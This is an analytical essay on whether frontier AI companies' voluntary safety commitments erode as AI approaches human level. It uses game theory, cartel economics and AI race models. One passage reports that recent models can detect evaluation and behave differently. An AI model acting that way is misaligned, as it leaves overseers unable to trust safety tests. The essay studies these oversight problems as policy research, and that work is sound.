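# Whether AI companies' voluntary safety commitments weaken as AI approaches human level

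## What the companies promised, and what "human level" means here

Since 2023 the companies that build the most capable AI systems have publicly promised to test new models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft, publish what they find and, in some cases, stop work on a model whose risks they cannot control. These commitments are voluntary. No law requires a company to make them, and the company can usually revise them later. Wang, Huang and colleagues observed in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) that much of AI policy worldwide rests on such promises. Critics expect companies to keep the promises while they are easy to keep and to abandon them as AI nears human level, when arriving first seems most valuable. Whether the critics are right depends a good deal on what the companies promised.

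### Promises made to governments

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The first commitment requires internal and external "red-teaming" of major new releases, in which testers deliberately try to make the system do harm. The tests are meant to cover risks including biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and a model's capacity to copy itself. Another commitment requires companies to publish a report on each significant release, including the safety evaluations. The preamble includes a general duty to make products safe before release, but none of the eight commitments includes a rule for what happens when the tests go badly.

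The promises also covered fewer models than they seem to. In the July version, those about particular models applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so they did not cover a model that only matched the frontier. Wang and colleagues note that the White House changed this for the September signatories, whose promises applied to models more powerful than the company's own best. The companies intended all of the promises to stand until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

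The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 go much further. The British and South Korean governments announced them at a summit in Seoul, and the sixteen signatories included the Chinese developer Zhipu. AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents, has the full text under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate countermeasures, and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. "In the extreme", the companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. The UK government's press release repeated that wording.

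The Seoul pledge makes no exception for when a rival goes ahead anyway, so on its face it is a unilateral commitment, which binds a company whatever its rivals do. A conditional commitment binds a company only if its rivals accept or meet a comparable standard. But the signatories kept a lot of discretion. They choose the thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and judge for themselves whether the remaining risk is low enough. Their approaches "may evolve", as long as the companies explain the changes publicly.

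### Company frameworks and the if-then rule

A frontier safety framework is a document in which a company sets out the dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Nine of the twelve had conditions for halting a release, and eight had conditions for halting development. The count predates Anthropic's rewrite of its framework in February 2026. Meta stated plainly in its framework that if a model reached the company's critical risk threshold and Meta could not mitigate the risk, "we will stop development".

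Most of the frameworks share a form that Anthropic (2026) calls "if-then". The company writes down a capability threshold in advance, for example enough skill in biology to help someone make a weapon, and tests new models against it. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must apply stricter safeguards, and if they are not ready, it waits. This form is appealing because nobody has to settle today how dangerous the models of two years from now will be. Anthropic has also called such rules "conditional", which invites confusion because the condition here is the model's ability, regardless of what rivals do.

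OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, while a model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI placed a model at the Critical level for the first time, which meant stronger safeguards were required. It judged that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

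Whether such a rule has any force depends on two judgments: whether the model has reached the threshold, and whether the safeguards are good enough. Some thresholds are numbers, such as xAI's requirement that its models answer fewer than one in twenty of a set of restricted biology and chemistry questions. Most are worded in ways that leave room for interpretation. Anthropic reported that some of its models had clearly approached a threshold, but its staff could not tell whether they had passed it. The company says it applied the stricter safeguards anyway in those cases, but it had also written the threshold, run the test and interpreted the result itself.

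Companies can also change the rule itself. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the staff member responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees. No government or competitor has a say. Anthropic must publish the new text, with a record of the differences, by the day it takes effect. The changelog lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026. OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, after Astra had come close to the Critical threshold (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). All twelve frameworks in METR's survey had some provision for updates.

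Breaking a voluntary commitment has few automatic consequences. The White House attached no penalties to its commitments and created no mechanism to monitor them. Wildeford points out in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that a company can withdraw from a voluntary promise at any time and for any reason, with small immediate repercussions. He sees two indirect sanctions. A company that backslides can lose its reputation and provoke governments into acting, though only if people are paying attention. And once a safety practice becomes common across an industry, a court may use it as the standard of reasonable care in a negligence suit, so a promise can acquire legal weight it didn't originally have. At Anthropic, staff can report suspected non-compliance, anonymously if they like. The company commits to notifying its board of any substantiated report that involves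 a material safety risk, and says it "may" tell the public.

Safety commitments are no longer entirely voluntary under California law. Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a frontier AI framework and to "comply with" it, which makes some breaches a legal matter. But developers still write their own frameworks, so a company that loosened its framework and then followed the new version would seem to meet that requirement.

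### Human-level AI and why research matters most

In this dispute, "human-level AI" means AI that can do most intellectual work, including AI research, about as well as skilled people. The companies rarely tie their commitments to such a broad standard. Several have instead set a threshold for automating AI research, though they define that threshold differently.

Anthropic considers its threshold met if its models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI progress runs at double its previous best pace and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Google DeepMind's threshold, as METR quoted it in 2025, was a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. OpenAI set its Critical level for self-improvement higher, at either a "superhuman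 research-scientist agent" or a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A system could therefore be human-level in the broad sense without reaching OpenAI's threshold, or meet Anthropic's while being poor at other work, such as law.

Research gets this attention because automating it could widen a company's lead. Suppose two companies progress at the same rate, six months apart, until the leader's models take over enough of the research to double its pace, as in Anthropic's second test. In the six months the follower takes to reach that point, the leader makes what would have been a year of progress at the old pace. The follower is still six months behind, but the gap in ability has doubled. Anthropic illustrates normal progress with a ninefold yearly gain in "effective scaleup", a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency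 of algorithms. On that figure, the leader's advantage goes from threefold to ninefold (this is arithmetic on Anthropic's illustration, not a forecast). That assumes a single doubling, and if each better model speeds up the work on the next one, the gap keeps widening.

That process is called recursive self-improvement. AI systems build better successors and, in the full form, do so without human involvement. OpenAI says it does not know how to achieve the full form safely, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

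The lead might not compound, though. The parts of research that are hard to automate could take up more and more of researchers' time and hold back the rest, and computing power could run short. Anthropic itself cautions that doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress. The argument about commitments may only require that executives believe a lead could compound, since they would then expect to lose far more from a pause of a few months than they do today.

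### How near the companies are, and how far apart

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI's coding agents rarely did high-level planning. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

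According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic reported on 17 September that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" is the second-highest level on an automation scale from the research group Epoch AI. At this level, a person gives a broad instruction and keeps watch while the AI does most of the work. Claude had not reached the top level, full autonomy, in any of the work Anthropic measured.

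Both companies are reporting on themselves, and Anthropic also used its own models as judges. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from internal records for July and sorted them into 542 types at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how much AI was involved in each, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the level of automation. The rise from 1% to 26% is steep enough that some of it is probably real, but the exact number deserves little weight. Neither company claims to have human-level AI.

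It is harder to say how far apart the leading developers are. The two announcements came eleven days apart, but the companies measured different things, so the timing is weak evidence of a close race. OpenAI counted 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every eight hours of human labour, and nobody can convert that into a share of work that AI "leads". Comparing the models on sale would not settle the matter either, because companies keep some models to themselves. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example. Anthropic expects that it will often not know enough about its competitors to tell whether it has the kind of lead on which some of its commitments depend.

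### What would count as weakening

The question is whether voluntary safety commitments weaken as AI approaches human level and, if so, whether AI's progress toward that level is the cause. A company might loosen a rule because rivals are close behind or because the rule was badly drafted, and outsiders may not be able to tell which. "Weaken" also has four meanings here, each requiring different evidence.

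- A company can break a promise. The text stands and the company acts against it, say by releasing a model within the scope of the White House commitments with no external red-teaming.
- A company can rewrite a promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its pledge to pause regardless of what rivals did. The reasons may be good ones, and some rewrites make a rule stricter.
- A company can read a promise narrowly. It leaves the text alone and decides that the case in hand falls outside it, perhaps because the model is not quite at the threshold. Outsiders will usually struggle to spot this, because the evidence is in the company's own test results.
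- The occasion for keeping a promise may never have come. In July 2026 Anthropic was still describing one such case, a developer that pauses while others press on without strong safeguards, as a situation that "has not yet arisen". Strictly speaking this is not weakening at all, but it is easy to mistake an untested promise for a strong one.

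## The argument that commitments give way as human-level AI comes near

OpenAI made a promise in its 2018 Charter, before any of these frameworks existed, that has not yet been tested. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people, and it was worried about "late-stage AGI development becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

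The clause is meant to reduce the incentive to race. If the runner-up joins the leader, coming second is less of a loss, and both have less reason to neglect safety in the final stage of development. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cites the clause as one way the company aligned its incentives with a good outcome. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is value-aligned and how close it is to AGI, and it would have to keep the promise just when doing so meant giving up the most.

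OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in 2026, but that April its chief executive published a new set of principles that contains no promise to stop competing. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is a forecast, and it doesn't specify what would trigger this cooperation. Altman also promised to be open about when, how and why the company's principles change, but he did not mention the Charter's promise to stop competing, so it's unclear whether OpenAI still considers itself bound by it.

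### From a worry to an argument

A year after the Charter, three OpenAI employees, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), restated its concern in economic terms in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They noted that safety work takes time and money, and that time is more valuable when a rival might finish first. If one company speeds up by putting less into safety, its rivals can expect to place lower in the race, which gives them a reason to do the same. In the worst case, they all keep cutting back on safety until even winning is barely worth it. They then finish in roughly the same order as they would have otherwise, but with more dangerous systems.

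This doesn't happen with medicines, even though speed to market matters there too. Askell and colleagues' best guess was that regulators, courts and customers make drug companies pay for more of the harm their failures cause. They thought the equivalent pressures on AI companies were weaker. They described their paper as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios, so it does not estimate how likely a race to the bottom is.

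OpenAI leaders Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever made a related point about later systems in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They wrote that the leading developers would need some coordination, perhaps including a yearly limit on the growth of AI capability, and that an international authority would probably have to inspect the largest projects. They saw voluntary steps by companies as a beginning, and accepted much lighter rules for weaker systems.

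Just after the Seoul summit, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, argued in *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient* (2024) that companies that make voluntary commitments "can violate them without serious repercussions", and that profit can weaken safety practices despite the best intentions. The Center still thought the voluntary policies were useful as one layer of defence, but it wanted binding law as well.

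Akash Wasil had already applied the argument to the last stage in a 2023 essay for OMFIF, a think tank on central banking and finance. Suppose Company A needs two years to work out how to control its system and fears that Company B is two months behind. If A pauses as promised and B continues at the same pace, B takes the lead after two months and is 22 months ahead when A restarts. Wasil expected A to feel pressure to break its policy. He added that Anthropic, among others, had written that a company may do so if it fears irresponsible competitors.

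By July 2026 many people inside the companies were saying much the same. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) covered a petition whose signatories included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The signatories held that "intense competitive pressure" kept any developer from slowing down alone. Altman told reporters that he had discussed with White House officials the need to pace development. These statements don't prove that slowing down would ruin a company, and it is also convenient for a company to believe that it can't stop unless everyone does.

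### Four reasons the last stage should be harder

The profit motive and weak enforcement exist long before AI nears human level. They could explain why promises are always weak, but not why a promise that holds in 2024 would fail in 2028. To explain that, the argument needs something that changes as AI advances, and there are four candidates.

Being first may become more valuable as AI approaches human level. Askell and colleagues considered a sudden leap in AI that leaves the next-best system the equivalent of years behind. They asked readers to imagine a company today with cyberattack and defence tools from more than a decade in the future. A similar gap could open without a sudden leap if automated research compounds a company's lead. With gaps this large, a company that delayed by a month would lose much more than a month's sales.

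There may also be less time to punish a broken promise. Rivals can retaliate, customers can leave, courts can award damages and legislatures can pass laws, but all of this takes time. Askell and colleagues pointed out in a footnote that fast progress, even without a sudden leap, could outpace regulation and liability. Development would then look "more like a one-shot game", which gives companies less reason to cooperate.

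Safety work may take longer as models become harder to check. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that oversight depends on being able to evaluate the system, and that this ability is already weakening. Recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and behave differently, and access to their weights and training logs doesn't solve that. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, a senior OpenAI scientist, says no developer has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". If he is right, a rule that once took a company a few weeks of testing to meet could start to take months.

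Rost also compared six arrangements for governing AI, from sentencing software in American courts to the frontier companies' voluntary commitments, and found more signs of strain where the AI was more capable. Rost explains that this isn't direct support for the whole argument, because the arrangements for the most capable systems are also weakly designed. Companies may have made their commitments voluntary for reasons unrelated to how capable the models are. Six cases can't show whether the strain comes from capability or from weak design.

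The last possible reason is that rivals become harder to observe. A company that mainly uses its best model for its own research has little reason to show it to anyone, so other companies can't tell whether it is keeping its promises or how far ahead it is. Askell and colleagues noted that cooperation depends heavily on how confident each side is that the other will cooperate too. A cautious executive who can't check may well assume that the rival is racing.

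### The prisoner's dilemma, played once and played repeatedly

Axios called the companies' position "the classic prisoner's dilemma". In that game two players each choose between cooperating and looking after themselves. Here, two AI companies can each keep a safety promise or break it and race. Say that each company gets 3 if both keep faith and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Racing then pays more whatever the rival does, 5 instead of 3 if the rival keeps faith and 1 instead of 0 if it doesn't. So both race and both get 1, although they could have had 3. (The numbers are made up, and only their order matters for this result.)

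Real companies choose whether to keep their commitments at every release and every large training run, so each can respond to what the other did last time. Suppose each keeps its commitment until the other breaks theirs, after which both race permanently. T is the payoff a company gets in the round in which it breaks its commitment, and d is the weight it puts on the next round's payoff compared with this one's. If d is 0.9, a payoff of 10 next round is worth 9 now. An impatient company has a low d, and so does a patient company that doubts there will be a next round.

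Keeping faith for ever is worth 3 + 3d + 3d² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − d). Breaking it now is worth T, then 1 in every later round, or T + d/(1 − d). Keeping faith is at least as good when

3/(1 − d) ≥ T + d/(1 − d).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) and rearranging gives

d ≥ (T − 3)/(T − 1).

The company keeps its promise if d is at least 0.50 when T is 5, but d has to be at least 0.93 when T is 30. A larger prize can therefore lead the company to break its promise even if it is as patient and principled as before.

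By breaking its promise, the company gains T − 3 today but loses 2 in every later round. At d = 0.9 those future losses are worth 18 today, so the company keeps its promise for any T up to 21. This follows the rule in *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Telser, 1980) that a party to an agreement with no outside enforcer stops if, and only if, the gain from stopping now exceeds the expected present value of carrying on. *A theory of self-enforcing agreements* (Telser, 2009) opens with Machiavelli's advice that a prudent ruler need not keep his word against his own interest once "the reasons which made him bind himself no longer exist".

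Three of the four reasons raise the weight on the future that a company needs. Starting from T = 5, the same algebra gives:

| Change to the game | Lowest d at which faith holds |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| The prize for breaking faith rises from 5 to 30 | 0.93 |
| Safety work takes longer, so mutual good faith pays 2 a round instead of 3 | 0.75 |
| Rivals take four rounds to notice, and the company that broke faith gets 5 in each | 0.84 |
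| All three changes together | 0.99 |

A shorter future can also break the promise, because it lowers the company's actual d. Suppose T is 30 and there is a 5% chance after each round that someone wins outright and the game ends. Even a perfectly patient company then has a d of 0.95, which is just enough to keep the promise. If the chance rises to 10%, d falls to 0.90 and the promise fails, even though the prize has not changed.

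If both companies know which round is the last, they race in every round. In the last round there is no future cooperation to protect, so both race. Both can foresee this, so good faith in the second-to-last round earns no reward, and they race then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that constant defection is the only outcome in which each player's plan remains the best reply at every point in the game.

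Taken literally, this argument implies that companies which expected a finish line should never have kept any of these promises, even in 2023. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people in long games of fixed length behave much as they do in games with no known end, except in the final few rounds. Even a slight doubt about whether the other player is strictly rational can make cooperation sensible. This should reassure people about the years well before human-level AI, but not about the final rounds as it comes near, which is when pessimists expect commitments to weaken.

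Nobody knows which round is the last in AI, or whether there is one, but d falls even if the companies only suspect that the end is near. Eswaran and Lewis (1983), in *Collusive Behaviour in Finite Repeated Games with Bonding*, found that under certain conditions players can keep cooperating in a game of fixed length if they post a bond. The voluntary AI commitments include no such bond.

### What cartels do when the stakes rise

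Economists have studied a similar problem in companies that tacitly keep their prices high. Each company could undercut the others, but the threat of a price war deters it. In *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, Rotemberg and Saloner (1986) found that the temptation to cheat is often greatest when demand is high. A company that undercuts its rivals takes nearly the whole market, so its gain depends on current demand. Its punishment is the loss of future profits, which depends on average future demand. In a big enough boom, the gain outweighs the punishment. In the working-paper version, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), they also found that full collusion survives in fewer states of demand when there are more companies or when companies care less about the future.

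The companies in this model usually foresee the temptation to cheat and prevent a collapse by settling for a lower price, at which cheating is no longer profitable. Nobody breaks the looser arrangement, so punishment never happens. If the AI case works in the same way, rising stakes should lead companies to rewrite their frameworks into something that each still has reason to keep. Open breaches would be rare, and a good record of compliance would be weak evidence that the promises had stayed as strict. Rotemberg and Saloner also considered companies that can choose only between full collusion and none, whose cooperation ends abruptly once demand passes a certain point. A pledge to stop altogether looks more like this second case than a rule about how much testing to do does, though most pledges to stop also leave room for revision.

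The comparison has an important limit, because booms in the model pass and a boom today doesn't predict demand tomorrow, while the stakes in AI may keep rising. Suppose every payoff in the two-company game becomes ten times as large, in this round and all later ones. The payoffs are then 30 for good faith, 10 for mutual racing and 50 for a breach. The lowest workable d is (50 − 30)/(50 − 10), which is still 0.50. If later rounds are worth even more than the present one, a company has more to lose by spoiling them. Rising stakes therefore weaken commitments only if the immediate reward for a breach grows faster than the value of continued cooperation, as it would if the winner could end the contest.

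The evidence from ordinary industries is also mixed. Rotemberg and Saloner found support for their theory in American railroads in the 1880s, car makers in the 1950s and cement prices. A later study of American manufacturing, *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, found little sign of price wars in concentrated industries during booms or recessions, although profit margins moved in ways that partly fitted the model. The theory shows how cooperation could fail when stakes are high, but it gives no reason to think that it always will.

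Cartels also differ from AI companies in that their restraint harms the public, so competition law tries to stop it. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the risk of an antitrust case may also deter AI companies from cooperating on safety, even where the public would benefit. A regulator could see an agreement between developers to pause if a model crosses some threshold as an agreement to restrict output. Companies may then be left with separate promises and little ability to make each depend on the others.

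### Where the argument could fail

The algebra is sound, but the payoffs are assumptions. Everything in it depends on four claims about the world: that first place is decisive, that safety slows a company down, that a catastrophe would cost the racer little, and that nobody outside can punish a breach. Each of them could be wrong. (Models built specifically for AI races vary several of these payoffs.)

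Askell and colleagues themselves doubted the claim about first place. First movers don't always have an advantage, and some research finds that latecomers more often do, because they can copy the leader's work and learn from its mistakes. AI development might also be a perpetual race to stay ahead. Companies would still feel pressure to hurry, but a company that broke a commitment could always face the consequences in a later round. Close competitors have the most reason to skimp on safety, whereas a company with a large lead can slow down and still be in front, so the danger may be greatest just before any company pulls far ahead. The useful evidence is how quickly followers have matched each new leading model, and whether the gaps widen as AI does more of the research.

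The claim that safety slows a company is also less certain than it sounds. OpenAI has called the choice between safety and capabilities a false dichotomy, saying that its best safety work came from working with its most capable models. Customers may also pay more for a system that does what they ask. The argument requires only that safety work speed a company up less than other uses of the same people and computers would. That seems likely for a long delay to a finished model, but much less likely for routine testing. The pauses that companies made in 2026 are the most direct evidence of how far safety measures set a company back, provided that one can tell what those companies lost and whether their rivals gained from it.

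The racer's own loss from a catastrophe is harder to estimate. Suppose a breach gains a company 30 but adds a one-in-ten chance of a disaster that would set it back 250. The expected loss is 25, so the breach is worth only 5, and the promise is as easy to keep as it was at the start. If the loss is large enough, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to what theorists call a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to keep its promise as long as the other does.

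There are two problems with this. First, a company can't pay out more than it owns, so, as Askell and colleagues observed, it may give too little weight to the very worst outcomes. The risk to their own lives could still deter the people running it, but only if they believed in it. Second, a company has reason to consider only the danger that its own breach would add. An executive who thinks a careless rival will cause the disaster anyway has little to gain by holding back, and may decide that the world is safer with their own company in front. A serious accident should raise a company's estimate of its own losses, so a company that carries on as before probably either expects those losses to be small or thinks its restraint would make no difference.

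Outsiders can already punish some breaches. A reader with experience of voluntary commitments in other industries objected to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter on this point, writing that companies that abandon a public promise can lose credibility and face claims for deceptive advertising or misleading their shareholders. Wildeford adds that voluntary standards often become law, as they did in aviation, where airlines' own safety practices became the basis for federal rules. Law can also apply to all competitors at once. Felstead cites the EU's AI Act, which requires every provider of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce their risks.

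Outside punishment affects a company's decisions only if it arrives while the company still has something to lose, and for AI it may come too late. Aviation had decades to move from voluntary practice to formal regulation, but AI companies' own targets for automating AI research are a few years away at most. Evidence from other industries can show how often voluntary rules became enforceable and how long that took. For AI, the first cases under laws such as California's Senate Bill 53 will show whether regulators can act on a breach before the next generation of models is released.

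## What formal models of an AI race predict

The repeated prisoner's dilemma takes its payoffs as given. Economists and AI researchers have also built models specific to AI, in which the payoffs come from how developers trade safety for speed. Almost none of these models includes promises. They are still relevant to voluntary commitments because they predict when a developer would want to give up speed for safety, and a company can easily keep a promise to do what it already wants to do.

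### Safety as a handicap in the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking more precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams and e = 1 makes losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

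The maximum μ sets how much ability matters compared with reducing precautions. If μ is small, the teams are nearly equal in ability, and a small reduction in precautions can decide the race.

Suppose two teams have e = 1 and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. If both choose the same s and one then lowers it by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. A win is worth s, so the team gains sε/μ. It also loses ε/2, because it would have won half the time anyway and those wins are now riskier by ε. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/2. If μ is 1, both teams take half the possible precautions and the chance of disaster is 50%. If μ is 2, they take every precaution.

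The same two teams behave worse when they know more. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | μ = 1 | μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

When every team can see the others' capabilities, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. If it took more, the runner-up could cut its own precautions, overtake it and still have some chance of building a working AI. Two teams that can see they are level therefore take almost no precautions. Even so, public knowledge of capabilities can be less risky than private knowledge. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 1, the risk is 42% if all capabilities are public and 56% if each team knows only its own. Armstrong and colleagues found that the risk was lowest when teams knew no one's capability,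 including their own, and that lower enmity always reduced it.

In the model, adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster. Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own, enmity between teams is at its maximum (e = 1), and capability counts twice as much as skimping on safety in deciding who wins (μ = 2). The risk is then zero with two teams and 60% with five. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams skimp on safety, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

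Each team in this model chooses only once, so no team can break a promise, punish a rival or catch up. The model also does not represent the passage of time. If we added the assumption that enmity rises as teams approach the finish, the formulas would show precautions falling, but that result would come entirely from the assumption.

### Short races, long races and pledges with penalties

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) found that the results of a race depend heavily on how soon a developer can win. In its model, a race lasts W rounds. A safe developer gives up some of its payoff each round and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe one gives up nothing and moves at a higher speed v. Developers earn a small benefit b every round, and the first to finish takes a prize B. A developer that is always unsafe loses everything with probability p. Simulated developers from a population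 play this game in pairs and tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most.

In a short race, the prize B is so large that the per-round benefit b and the cost of safety can be ignored. If two developers are both safe and take W rounds to finish, each earns B/(2W) a round on average. If both are unsafe, they finish v times as fast but survive with probability 1 − p, so each earns an average of v(1 − p)B/(2W) a round. So both earn more by being safe together than by being unsafe together if p is greater than 1 − 1/v.

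Safe behaviour spreads only if the risk is higher than the level at which developers would all be better off being safe, because an unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe one. Against an opponent who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, the safe strategy does better only if the risk, p, is greater than 1 − 1/(3v), where v is the speed of unsafe developers relative to safe ones. If unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast, developers would all be better off being safe when the risk is above 33%, but safe behaviour spreads only when it is above 78%. Between the two, developers drift towards being unsafe. Below 33%, developers earn the most if they all take the risk, though this doesn't count the effects on anyone else.

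In the model by Han and colleagues, which strategy wins depends on the length of the race. They set the prize at 10,000 and the benefit per round at 4. Over 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 a round, and the unsafe strategy takes over at a 60% risk. Over a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 a round, and the safe strategies win at the same risk. One of these strategies starts safe and then copies the rival's last move, but this kind of reciprocity isn't enough for safety to win in a short race.

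Han and colleagues' result resembles the claim that promises hold early and fail late, but it compares two different races rather than the early and late stages of one. The developers in their model never reconsider their strategy as the finish gets closer. If companies did reconsider at each stage, the remaining race would keep getting shorter, and they might well abandon restraint near the end.

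Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a version of the race in pairs. Unsafe moves advanced players 1.5 steps instead of 1, but added to their risk of losing out at the end. The experimenters expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. Players' general taste for risk did not predict their choices either. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and when they were behind. Both patterns come from unplanned analyses, and the effect of race position was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest regressions. The players were also not executives whose companies were at stake. Still, the result suggests that a company might abandon a promise because it has fallen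 behind, regardless of how close human-level AI is.

A later version of the model, in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), lets two developers pledge to be safe in every round. The pledge takes effect only if both agree. If a developer signs and then cheats, an outside institution can slow it down, or its rival can do so by giving up some of its own speed. A developer that never signed faces no penalty.

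The penalty matters because a developer could otherwise sign a pledge, wait for its rival to slow down and then race. Slowing that developer removes the speed advantage it gained by cheating. Han and colleagues concluded that voluntary pledges need enforcement like this to work, and that enforced pledges improved safety in the range of risks where developers would otherwise tend to become unsafe. Punishing every unsafe developer, whether or not it had signed, did harm when the risk was low, because it held back progress that benefited everyone in the model. Regulators rarely know in advance how high the risk is, so Han and colleagues saw an advantage in letting developers decide whether to sign.

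Most of the promises that AI companies have made include neither a condition that rivals sign too nor an agreed penalty for cheating.

### How much delay a racing company would accept

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much competition speeds up AI companies. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. A larger share gets the lab to the end of the period sooner but leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them stand to gain.

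Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, which adds up the risk over the whole period. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

- V is the cumulative hazard that the extra month would remove if every lab took it. A value of 1% is about one percentage point of catastrophe risk when the total risk is low, and less when it is high.
- N is the number of labs, here 3.
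- r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25%. It is what a lab loses by receiving the same payoff a month later.
- κ (kappa) is how much a head start matters, here 0.075. A lead of one year multiplies a lab's odds of beating a given rival to the prize by 2.5.
- π is the share of the labs' combined final value that goes to the winner as a prize, here 0.5. (It has nothing to do with circles.)

Suppose that one of N labs slows down by a month. Its own models account for only 1/N of the industry's hazard, so the total falls by V/N, or V/3 if there are three labs. The lab loses r by waiting and κ(N − 1)π/N because its odds of winning the prize get worse. The delay is worthwhile if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N, and multiplying through by N gives the condition above.

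With Gan's numbers, Nr is 0.75% and κ(N − 1)π is 7.5%, so a racing lab accepts a month's delay only if it removes at least about 8.3% of the hazard. Under a common rule that slows every lab together, the industry gets the full reduction V and no lab loses its place. The only loss comes from discounting, so a month's delay that removes 0.25% of the hazard is enough. A racing lab therefore turns down many delays that all three labs would accept together.

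| | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

These results are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and Gan describes them as inputs to a scenario. Gan also assumed that racing labs use half their computing power for research and chose κ to match, so the model shows how much the prize must matter to labs if they race this hard, not whether they would.

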